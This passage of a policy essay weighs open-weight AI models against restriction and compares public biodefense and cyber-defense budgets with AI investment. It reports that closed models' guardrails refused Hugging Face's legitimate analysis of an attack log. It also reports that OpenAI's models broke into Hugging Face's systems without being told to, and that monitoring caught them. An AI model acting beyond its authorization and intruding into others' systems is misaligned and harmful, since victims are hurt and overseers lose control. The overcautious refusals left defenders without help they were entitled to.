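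Axios observed that a company's business helps to predict its view of open weights. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips whenever another model finds users. Business interest explains Nvidia's position better than those of OpenAI and Google, which signed the letter although they mostly sell access to closed models. But signing did not oblige either company to publish anything, so their signatures are weak evidence of how much they would give up for open weights.

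### Comparable models for attackers and defenders

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but still oppose a ban. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Closed models can also be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't see, and relying on a few of them gives a country single points of failure. Many more people can look for flaws in an open model and build safeguards for it, as programmers do with open-source software.

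The argument shows that defenders need capable models, but publishing the weights gives attackers the same models. A program like OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber tries to give them only to defenders, who then depend on OpenAI. The comparison with open-source software is also only partly sound. A volunteer who finds a bug in Linux can read the faulty line, repair it and send everyone an update, but nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading a model's weights that way, and an update doesn't stop someone from keeping the old version to misuse it.

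The signatories mainly offer openness itself as the defense. They don't propose buying vaccines or hiring software maintainers in return for leaving models unrestricted. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but they don't describe a harm that would justify limiting open weights, so readers can't tell when a restriction would stop being premature.

### What happened at Hugging Face

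The letter does not mention the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, but its supporters soon did. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring software, which uses language models to sort alerts, flagged the break-in. Staff then had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first sent the material to closed models, whose guardrails blocked it because it was full of real attack commands. Forlini identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

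The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that Z.ai had released about a month earlier, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They traced the attacker's steps in hours rather than the usual days. No stolen passwords or other data from the log left the company.

The episode shows that guardrails can stop a legitimate defender during an attack. It also shows the value of a model that runs locally, because a company under attack has good reason not to send its secrets outside. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that an American model attacked an American company, which turned to a Chinese model for help. This bears on the measures that officials were discussing that month. If Washington had already barred American companies from using Chinese open models, Hugging Face would have had to find another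 model.

The closed models failed because of their guardrails, however, which a company can change for customers it trusts. In a Reuters report, Soni and Singh quoted OpenAI as saying that it had since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program. Earlier vetting might have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its data outside the company. Government policy may also be partly to blame. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the Trump administration had made companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. Anthropic had added a stricter filter to Fable 5 to end the model's suspension.

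Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued in Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026) that attackers ignore guardrails and that open source is the fastest way to give every defender the same capabilities. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* cautions that attackers can download the same models and that most corporate security teams lack the computing power and skill to run them. A small hospital could rent an open model from a cloud company, but it would have to send its data off-site and would still need someone who could interpret the results.

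Some retellings went further than the evidence. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) claims that Hugging Face could fix the problem "only because" it had open models. Hugging Face describes using GLM-5.2 to analyze the attack, but it made the repairs by closing the flaw, rebuilding machines and replacing passwords. The Cato Institute wrongly named Claude as the attacker. Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised choosing and testing a local model before an attack.

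### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

The letter gives little of the reasoning for relying on defense instead of restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor provide it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and a 2026 essay, both published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that any control built into a model is limited because whether a request is harmful depends on its context, which the model often lacks. A criminal who wants to steal an employee's password may ask for a persuasive email, and so may a marketing department. A model strict enough to refuse the criminal would refuse the marketers too. Hugging Face had this problem in reverse, since a request from its investigators looked like one from an attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defenses at later steps, such as email filters, browser warnings and staff training. In biology,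 they would check DNA orders and track dangerous materials.

They object that nonproliferation "relies on a single chokepoint", while resilience spreads defenses across society. One leak of a model's weights, or one discovery that makes training much cheaper, could undo a policy that depends on keeping the model scarce. Restriction also leaves more products running on fewer models, so one flaw can affect all of them. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

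An example with invented numbers shows why a single chokepoint is brittle. Suppose a restriction keeps nine in ten would-be attackers from getting the model they need, and four independent defenses each stop half the attacks that reach them.

| What society relies on | Attacks that succeed | After one measure fails |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction alone | 10% | 100% |
| Four defenses alone | 6.25% | 12.5% |
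| Both | 0.6% | 6.25% if the restriction fails, 1.25% if one defense fails |

The four defenses weaken gradually, while the restriction fails all at once. But society is safest with both, so the chokepoint argument is a reason not to rely on restriction alone, rather than a reason to give it up. The example also makes the defenses look stronger than they are by assuming that they fail separately. A hospital without security staff may miss the warning, the update and the backup in the same week.

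To reject restriction altogether, Narayanan and Kapoor need to show that it is too burdensome, and they rely on the argument that it would have to escalate. They think the gap between the best models and publicly available ones is a few months at most. A government that wanted to keep a capability from criminals for longer would have to restrict open models, then restrict customers' access to capable closed ones, and then license new releases. They ask supporters of nonproliferation where they would stop, and whether they would accept limits on researchers' freedom to move between countries. Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously expensive, but once it was built, governments didn't have to rebuild it every few years. Controls on AI would need constant tightening, and later technologies would prompt demands for the same treatment.

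Their historical examples give mixed support. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft of a bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online, but Congress passed a narrower version. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later officials undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Officials overreached in both cases but ended up with less restriction than they had wanted. FBI surveillance, which grew after a wave of dynamite attacks, is a better example of a power that lasted.

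Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it guards against harms nobody has demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause them, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The suspension of Fable 5 did all three. A testing law passed by Congress would follow the normal process, but it would still burden developers for what criminals might do. In the 2025 essay, they add that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Funding defenses doesn't limit anyone's freedom in that way, so they would have a reason to prefer it to restriction even if both prevented equal harm.

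Narayanan and Kapoor concede that good testing before release could give defenders more time, and that limiting access to advanced systems may be useful in the short run. They also regard export controls on chips as a modest measure. Their position is close to Toner's view that a delay is worth having if defenders use it. But they argue that if controls can gain only a few months, governments should urgently spend those months on defense.

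They also accept that the defenses may come late. Their best evidence that society can absorb such abilities is that programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years and became standard tools for defenders. But they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to face real risk, as companies did when the early internet first exposed them to attack and 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines. The evidence from Glasswing makes this concession more important, because even organizations that received reports of serious flaws often had nobody to fix them.

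### Agreement on resilience and its limits

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor sorted resilience policies into four groups and hoped that people with very different views of AI could support three of them.

- Society's foundations, such as a free press and fair labor markets.
- The capacity to respond, including research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers and more technical expertise in government.
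- Specific protections, such as early warning systems, help for defenders who adopt AI, and legal protection for whistleblowers.
- Spreading power, through open model releases, competition and several regulators instead of one.

They do not expect agreement on the last group of policies, because open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would still pursue those policies, cautiously and ready to change course. Their argument against restriction therefore depends partly on a forecast that AI will remain a tool people can control. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a speculative risk.

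Both sides can cite the July attack. Nobody had told OpenAI's models to break into other companies' systems. Yet Hugging Face's monitoring caught them and its staff removed them, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenses against misaligned systems to work. A more capable system might have been harder to catch. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast but suggests that their policies may be right. It argues that if AI is unlike earlier technologies, slowing down defenders while adversaries speed up is even more dangerous.

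Narayanan and Kapoor explain what happens if the defenses fail better than the letter does. They warn that governments that do not invest heavily in resilience may have to take extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well. This gives people who want to keep models open a strong reason to campaign for public funding for defenses.

They say such budgets are lacking partly because many agencies would have to act together, which is hard when American government has accumulated too many procedures and points where someone can block a decision. Restrictions are also morally satisfying because they put the burden on the companies that create the risk. In the 2026 essay, they complain that Washington had not acted even on measures both sides supported, such as transparency rules and protection for safety researchers.

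This explanation weakens their proposal, because if the federal government is bad at the work resilience requires, a restrictionist can reasonably doubt that the defenses will be ready in time. The late DNA screening policy and the cancelled vaccine projects support that doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the country needs a government able to do such things whatever happens with AI. That is true, but it doesn't protect hospitals that are exposed this year.

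### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered the letter on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's site, in which he rejected a ban on open weights. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they widen access, increase competition and give customers more control.

His main concern is that an authoritarian government will build AI more powerful than America's and use it for military dominance or repression, and misuse is his second. He argued that the first danger doesn't depend on whether that government publishes the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret for its army. Banning American companies from using Chinese open models would not reduce this danger. It would not stop misuse either, because the criminals who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

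Besides chip controls, Amodei wants action against industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese developers come within a few months of American ones despite having fewer chips. If he is right, less distillation would probably lengthen the diffusion lag and give defenders more time. The letter's signatories defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique. But they also want the law to deal with unlawful copying, and Amodei claimed he was proposing the same kind of targeted measure.

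Amodei's third measure is mandatory testing. He thinks the tests should settle whether open models pose extra risk and whether developers can reduce that risk, and he pointed to research on new training methods that might make open models safer. The tests would have to be worldwide, and he thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it would be in danger too.

Open and closed models can take the same test, but failing it would affect their makers differently. The maker of a closed model could add filters and keep monitoring its customers. The maker of an open model could not rely on either after publishing the weights, so it might have to withhold them. Mandatory testing could therefore become a de facto ban on the most capable open models. This is fair if the danger is real, but open-source advocates have reason to care who writes the tests and who decides what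 counts as failing.

David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield companies like his from competition and said that this had never been his goal. His testing rule would apply to Anthropic as well, but limits on chips and distillation would hamper some of its cheapest rivals, so both his commercial interest and his security argument favor those limits.

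Amodei's main disagreement with the letter is that he doubts broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He is especially doubtful in biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while vaccines take far longer. The signatories did not claim that access necessarily favors defenders, but they made a general claim about safety, and all their examples of defenders came from software. Amodei has the better argument in biology, because a company can repair its own code the day a model finds the flaw, but an open model cannot vaccinate a city's residents.

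### Pacing the Frontier

The next day employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

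Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported the total a day later. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduced one count from the first day, when the signatories included 546 people at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of each company's staff based on LinkedIn numbers. OpenAI's chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist and Amodei signed, as did Dean Ball, a drafter of the AI Action Plan who now works at OpenAI.

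OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI had joined the open-weights letter only days before, and the two positions are compatible. A government could slow the largest training runs while letting developers publish models well behind the frontier. Doing both becomes harder as open models catch up, which Moonshot claimed Kimi K3 had done.

Unlike the open-weights letter, the staff statement treats restriction and defense as complements. Its signatories want the option to "buy time" to address risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the same reason in a podcast quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), saying that companies might have to slow down so that society could harden itself against new capabilities.

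Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, rejected this reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes him as calling the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. Soares doubted that human security measures would be any use against self-improving machines. In his view, time is valuable only if people use it to avoid building such machines, so no amount of defense funding would complete the plan.

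### What the July texts ask of government

Nvidia and its partners came closest to requesting money for defense. They launched the Open Secure AI Alliance the same day as Amodei's post, to build and share open security tools. Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort, although some members have contributed working software. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* urged governments and companies to invest in shared infrastructure for AI defense, including attack simulators and tools for testing systems, but named no sum.

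| July text | What its backers want from government | Public money for biological or cyber defense |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weights letter, 24 July | Computing power for startups and researchers, shared training assets, no premature limits on open models | None requested |
| Open Secure AI Alliance, 27 July | No blanket limits on open models, investment in shared security tools | Cyber tools, no amount |
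| Amodei's post, 27 July | Chip controls, action against distillation, mandatory tests | None requested |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July | Support for an international effort to build tools for pacing AI | None requested |

The open-weights letter's shared training assets would include datasets and evaluation frameworks, some of which could help security researchers. The staff statement's request would cost public money, because someone would have to develop ways to verify that a rival has slowed down. But no request in the table would fund vaccines, air filters or volunteer maintainers' time.

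Leaving something out of a short letter doesn't mean opposing it. Amodei had signed the June letter in favor of DNA screening, and each text responded to a particular worry about AI policy. Still, the writers all had Washington's attention that week, and apart from Nvidia's sentence about shared tools, they used it to discuss how the government should treat AI companies. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation. A few companies gain or lose a great deal from a rule about models, so they organize quickly, while the many people a better-defended water system would protect mostly don't know they need it.

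Earlier statements against restriction had a similar gap. In October 2023, just before Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, Mozilla published a joint statement arguing that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. The signatories called for investment in open source and open science to support independent research, help regulators monitor large AI systems and let new companies enter the field, but they did not ask for medical countermeasures or money to secure hospitals.

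The 2024 dispute over California's SB 1047 was about what the state could demand of developers. Opponents, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, objected to the burden on developers and the risk to open models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The bill would also have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, similar to the computing power that the 2026 letter requests. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that some opponents were companies protecting their own interests. They say many of the scholars thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority based on unconvincing predictions, an objection that better-funded defenses would not have addressed.

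## Public spending on defense beside private spending on AI

None of the July texts asked Congress to restore a particular defensive program, although the White House had proposed cutting several that spring. On 3 April 2026, four days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the White House published its budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began that October. Congress decides what to spend, and it often refuses the cuts a president wants.

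### Counting biodefense

The US government has no single biodefense budget. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former officials, explained in *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) that each department negotiates its own request with the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and separate congressional subcommittees then decide on the requests. Congress later ordered OMB to add up biodefense funding across the government every year. OMB's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) counted $12.1 billion for fiscal 2022 across 16 departments and agencies, and a request of $11.3 billion for 2023. A later edition is hard to find.

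The total depends on what counts as biodefense. OMB left out emergency Covid money and classified programs, and departments had to estimate how much of each mixed program to include. Leader's Edge (2025), an insurance trade magazine, arrived at more than $20 billion for 2024 by counting the whole budgets of agencies that do some biodefense work. The narrowest count covers only the health department's spending on medical countermeasures. *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), from the department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which contains BARDA, puts that spending at $6.7 billion in fiscal 2025.

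Individual budget lines show a clearer trend. The table combines the enacted amounts in ASPR's (2026) operating plan with the request in its *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. Congress funded fiscal 2025 mostly by extending the 2024 amounts, so those two columns match. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Budget line | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
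| BARDA (late-stage development) | 1,015 | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 | −38% |
| Project BioShield (first purchases) | 825 | 825 | 850 | 725 | −15% |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 980 | 1,000 | 938 | −6% |
| Pandemic influenza | 315 | 315 | 308 | 308 | None |
| Hospital preparedness grants | 240 | 240 | 240 | 0 | −100% |

Congress raised the first three lines slightly in 2026, and the White House then asked to cut all three. About $105 million of the BARDA cut would only move salaries to a new management line. Excluding that transfer, the cut is about $291 million, or 28%. The stockpile's salaries would move too.

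The largest increase would go to a line called Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense, which would grow from $10 million to $327 million. Most of the new money would help companies make and store drug ingredients in the United States. That would be useful in any drug shortage but would not fund vaccine development. The request would also end the Medical Reserve Corps, a network of more than 260,000 volunteers that costs $6.2 million a year, or about $24 per volunteer.

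The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks outbreaks, but its budget also pays for much work unrelated to biodefense. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the CDC's core public health funding was $9.2 billion in fiscal 2026, almost the same as the year before. The White House requested $5.5 billion for 2027, but part of the drop comes from moving several programs out of the CDC.

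### How much the agencies think they need

In July 2026, three months after the White House asked for these cuts, ASPR published an estimate that the health agencies needed $66.9 billion for countermeasures from fiscal 2025 through 2029 and that flat funding would leave them $33.5 billion short. The gap is somewhat overstated because ASPR based flat funding on the president's 2026 request, and Congress had enacted more. Using the enacted amounts for BARDA's accounts and the stockpile reduces the gap to about $31.5 billion.

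About 65% of the estimated need is for emerging diseases and for tools that work against many threats. That emphasis makes sense if AI makes it harder to predict which pathogen an attacker would choose. But the agencies estimated the need without regard to competing priorities, which tends to make the estimate high. For fiscal 2027 they estimated that BARDA's three accounts (development, BioShield and pandemic influenza) needed $13.7 billion. The White House had requested $1.7 billion, and Congress had provided $2.2 billion in 2026. The Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry coalition whose members would receive some of the money, asked for $2.8 billion, about a fifth of the agencies' figure.

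The coalition may have asked for what it thought Congress would accept, so its number doesn't prove that the agencies are wrong. A bigger problem is that Congress can't tell from a five-year total what to buy first. In CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations complained that the document contains no cohesive plan and that the agencies' divided responsibilities make it hard to set priorities. The law requires a new edition by 15 March every year. The previous one came out in March 2024, and this one appeared more than 21 months into the 60 it covers.

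### Cyber defense and CISA

OMB publishes a yearly total for cybersecurity in civilian agencies. GovWin IQ's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026) compares these totals across editions. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian agencies | 13.0 | 12.3 | 12.5 | 12.2 |
| CISA | 2.9 | 2.9 | About 2.7 | 2.5 |

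OMB revises these totals. A year earlier it had put 2025 at $12.6 billion, so part of the drop from 2024 comes from the revision. The White House had asked for $11.7 billion for 2026 and now expects agencies to spend $12.5 billion, so the 2027 total may also rise.

The civilian total leaves out the Defense Department, and much of it pays agencies to protect their own networks. The Department of Veterans Affairs would get nearly $1.1 billion and the Social Security Administration $330 million. That money would protect people's records and benefits but would not directly help a town water company. FedScoop reported that the White House wanted civilian spending on all information technology (IT) to rise from $67.9 billion to $75.7 billion. Cyber defense would therefore fall from the equivalent of 18% of IT spending to 16%.

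The proposed changes to cyber budgets vary a lot between departments. The Justice Department's would grow by a third. CSO Online's *The cyber winners and losers in Trump’s 2027 budget* (2026) reported that the National Science Foundation, which funds university security research, would lose half of its cyber budget.

CISA is the agency most directly concerned with defending organizations outside the government, and reports of the proposed cut to its budget range from $361 million to $707 million. CyberScoop (2026) suggested that the documents might use different starting points, because Congress had not yet passed the department's 2026 budget. A transfer probably also explains part of the gap. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) reported that about $300 million would move into CISA from an office that deals with weapons of mass destruction.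 Cutting $707 million from existing work and adding the transferred money would leave a net cut of about $400 million, close to the $386 million that Cybersecurity Dive reported.

The 2026 figure in the table is uncertain too. According to GovWin IQ's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2026 Budget Request Highlights*, the White House wanted to cut CISA by $495 million that year. CSO Online reported that Congress had restored $361 million of this, but that report came before the final law passed, and CyberScoop gives $361 million as the size of the 2027 cut.

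Under the staffing plans, CISA would lose 867 of 3,732 positions, including 120 of the 145 in the division that works with outside partners. It would also have fewer regional security advisers and less money for training infrastructure operators. Yet the June 2026 executive order directed CISA to use its existing budget to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools. The health department is unlikely to make up the difference, since ASPR's line for cybersecurity and infrastructure protection in health care is $1.8 million a year, or about $290 for each of the country's roughly 6,100 hospitals.

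### Britain and the European Union

British and European budgets use different definitions, so only rough comparisons are possible. The British government's 2023 biological security strategy put government spending on biological security at about £1.5 billion a year, or about $29 per person. OMB's 2022 count for the United States is about $36 per person. Britain planned to spend £2.6 billion on cyber defense over the three years to 2025, including the replacement of old government computers. That is about $17 per person a year, compared with $38 for American civilian cyber defense in 2024.

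The European Union's health emergency authority, HERA, began with a planned budget of €6 billion for 2022 to 2027, or a little over €2 per resident a year. The EU's Digital Europe program set aside about €1.6 billion for cybersecurity over seven years. These sums are small mainly because national governments pay for most health care, policing and network security. Adding the 27 national budgets to the EU's would give a fairer comparison, but only if every country counted the same things.

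### Setting the budgets against AI investment

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to a count made after first-quarter earnings (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That averages about $2 billion a day. In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

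| Public budget, fiscal 2026 | Amount | Time the four companies take to spend as much | Their capital spending per public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA's main line | $1.05 billion | 13 hours | $690 |
| CISA | About $2.7 billion | 33 hours | $270 |
| BARDA, BioShield, stockpile and influenza | $3.2 billion | 39 hours | $226 |
| All civilian cyber defense | $12.5 billion | 6 days | $58 |

The ratios exaggerate the imbalance, partly because a data center lasts for years, while most of CISA's budget pays for this year's staff and services. If the companies' purchases last six years on average, the $725 billion comes to about $121 billion a year, or ten times the civilian cyber budget instead of 58 times. The true annual cost is higher because equipment bought in earlier years is still wearing out. Some of the money also goes to warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and defenders will use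 some of the new chips.

Companies also buy most cyber defense themselves. The research firm Gartner forecast in 2025 that organizations worldwide would spend about $240 billion on information security in 2026. The four companies' capital spending is about three times that. Biodefense has no private market of this size, because few customers will pay for a vaccine against a disease that nobody has caught. In a related example from Moulange's essay on defensive acceleration, GlaxoSmithKline worked on a tuberculosis vaccine for 24 years before in effect shelving it in favor of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology.

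A defense can cost far less than the technology it protects against. Respirators for 50 million workers and air filters for every American classroom might cost $3 billion together. DNA screening and a national program to sequence sewage might add less than $100 million a year. By these rough guesses, the total equals about 37 hours of the companies' spending. ASPR's five-year estimate, which is probably too high, equals about five weeks of it.

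The ratio of defensive spending to AI investment is a poor measure of whether a defense is underfunded. A more useful measure is what the next dollar would buy, which depends on the program. Volunteer software maintainers already know about more flaws than they can fix, so paying for more of their time would probably help at once. Doubling a vaccine budget would do less in the first year, because laboratories and factories would take time to expand. The comparison does suggest that the economy has the money, and that AI companies could pay for much of the work without noticeably changing their plans.

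### From a budget request to a working tool

Public money also arrives slowly. CISA's procurement account, which buys security systems such as network monitoring, is a good example because OMB (2026) publishes the documents that release the account's money.

| Stage of CISA's fiscal 2025 procurement money | Date | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| White House sends its request to Congress | 11 March 2024 | 0 |
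| Fiscal year begins under temporary funding | 1 October 2024 | 7 |
| Congress and the president complete the full-year law | 15 March 2025 | 12 |
| OMB approves another version of the spending schedule | 24 August 2026 | 29 |
| Last day to commit the money to new contracts | 30 September 2027 | 43 |

Agencies had begun preparing the request in 2023. After the law passed, CISA still couldn't spend all the money at once, because OMB releases appropriated money in portions. The August 2026 schedule was the third version that year, so CISA had probably been able to use some of the money earlier. But it could legally sign a contract in September 2027 with money that the White House had requested in March 2024. The contractor would then have to deliver the system, and someone would have to install it and train the staff.

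An 11-month buffer would have ended before Congress passed the law. Late budgets make the problem worse, because temporary funding usually bars agencies from starting new programs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security's 2026 budget became law 27 days after the White House sent its request for 2027. The 2026 fiscal year had begun seven months earlier.

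The 2027 request conflicted with the new law. It would put the national biosurveillance center, which combines warnings of outbreaks, in CISA, although the law had just moved the center to the secretary's office. The law also sent an $84 million biological support program to the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

The White House finished its 2027 budget request too early to take account of the public announcement of Mythos Preview. The first regular budget it could plan around such models is for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027, 18 months after the announcement. Open models usually catch up in four to eight months. Congress can add money sooner, and agencies can redirect existing funds, but redirecting funds takes staff from other work.

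Medical countermeasures involve more agencies and programs. The National Institutes of Health pays for early research, BARDA takes over the most promising candidates, and the Food and Drug Administration decides whether to approve them. BioShield makes the first purchases, and the stockpile then buys and replaces the product from its own annual budget. By July 2026, two products had recently moved into the stockpile's budget, and up to 11 more were due by 2029. ASPR warned that the stockpile's funding had not kept pace, and that products with no other customers, which taxpayers had paid to develop, might no longer be made.

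### Emergency money and prizes

Congress can move quickly when it sees an emergency. On 24 February 2020 the White House asked for $2.5 billion for Covid, and 11 days later, on 6 March, the president signed a law that provided $8.3 billion. But by then the virus's sequence had been public for 55 days, and the disease was already spreading in the United States. Emergency money can pay to finish a vaccine, but it comes too late to fund the prototype that would have sped up the vaccine's development.

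Prizes avoid the delay of choosing contractors. DARPA's contest took two years and $29.5 million to produce seven working systems. An agency still has to obtain the money first, and a prize works only if the organizers can define success in advance. DARPA could do this easily because it scored systems on software flaws it had planted. Nobody can safely run a comparable contest for stopping a new pandemic, but a prize for a cheaper respirator or a quieter air filter would be practical.

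### Promising to buy

Under an advance purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product if a company succeeds in making it. Suppose a drug costs $300 million to develop and has a 20% chance of working. A company will develop it only if success would earn more than $1.5 billion, since 20% of $1.5 billion is $300 million. A government that promised that much profit would pay nothing 80% of the time. On average it would spend $300 million, the same as on a grant, but the company would bear the cost of failure.

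A government promise to buy a product works best for large companies, or for products that are nearly finished. BioShield began in 2004 with $5.6 billion for ten years. One of its first big contracts promised the small company VaxGen $877.5 million for an anthrax vaccine, to be paid on delivery. VaxGen had trouble with the vaccine, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006. The same month, Congress created BARDA, which can pay companies during development.

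The best-known success involved such a product. In 2007, governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of childhood pneumonia. They offered to add $3.50 to the price of each early dose, and the money would cover about 430 million doses. In return, manufacturers agreed to sell later doses to poor countries for no more than $3.50. The first of those countries began vaccinating under the agreement in late 2010, nearly four years after the promise, even though one vaccine had been on sale in rich countries since 2000.

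Commitments could work faster for simpler goods. A government that promised to buy 10 million reusable respirators a year for five years would give factories a reason to expand now. But it would need authority from Congress to make a five-year promise, because most appropriations last only a year or two.

### The OpenAI Foundation and other private money

Philanthropists can decide on grants in weeks. The largest new commitment comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's resilience work, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. The resilience work covers biological threats, cyber defense, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people.

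The foundation expects to spend more than $1 billion across all its programs over the following year. It has also promised $25 billion "in the years ahead", but that money will be split between resilience and research on curing disease, and Zaremba did not say how it would be divided or when it would be spent. The $130 million is less than half of the White House's proposed cut to BARDA, even after allowing for the salaries. If a third of the $25 billion went to resilience over ten years, that would be about $830 million a year, more than BARDA's main budget line would get under the 2027 request.

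Some of the foundation's priorities match what governments neglect. In biology, it wants defenses that work against any pathogen, including protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and early detection. In cyber defense, it plans to focus on organizations that can't afford to protect themselves, which Glasswing had trouble reaching.

Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on the technical problem of making AI do what people intend. He says he and his colleagues now consider this only one part of the work. His essay doesn't address whether better defenses should lead to looser or tighter rules for models.

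The foundation is an awkward source of money for resilience because much of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI. Its resilience budget would shrink if the company failed, and critics may doubt that it would fund research showing that OpenAI's products should be withdrawn. Philanthropy also can't keep a factory on standby for 20 years or require a hospital to install a patch. It is better suited to testing a defense before a government takes over the cost. CEPI already combines philanthropic and government money, but by September 2026 it had pledges for only a small part of what it wanted.

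### Levies and dedicated funds

A dedicated fund would mean that defensive programs didn't have to compete for money in each year's budget. Presidents have proposed this without success. In 2022 Joe Biden asked for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for biological threats. By ASPR's *FY 2025 President's Request*, the proposal had shrunk to $20 billion. Congress provided neither amount. The Belfer Center's proposed trust fund for outbreak monitoring is a smaller version of the idea, and the researchers behind it also want mandatory tests of AI models.

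Proposals to make AI companies pay have mostly been about jobs. Amodei suggested in a 2025 interview that AI companies might give the government about 3% of the revenue from their models to redistribute. That year, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed an AI Horizon Fund, in which the companies would pay for worker training and infrastructure. Either proposal could be adapted to pay for defenses. Open-source advocates are less likely to support a levy that makes publishing a model more expensive.

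What the government taxes therefore matters as much as the rate. A tax on revenue would barely affect a developer that gives its weights away, but it would raise prices for customers of closed models. A tax on the computing power used in training would treat open and closed models alike, but a developer with no revenue from a model would have trouble paying it. A 0.5% levy on the four companies' planned capital spending would raise about $3.6 billion, more than the combined 2026 budgets for BARDA, BioShield, the stockpile and pandemic influenza. It would be easy to collect from a few large firms, but it would tax an ordinary cloud server as heavily as one that trains a frontier model and would not reach Chinese developers.

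Drug companies already pay fees that support the Food and Drug Administration's reviewers, and they accept this partly because they get faster decisions. AI companies would get no such direct return from buying air filters for schools. A dedicated tax also protects a program only as long as legislators keep renewing it. Congress paid for Superfund, which cleans up toxic waste, with taxes on oil and chemicals from 1980, but let them expire in 1995 and didn't begin to restore them until 2021.

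### Whether both camps have backed the same spending

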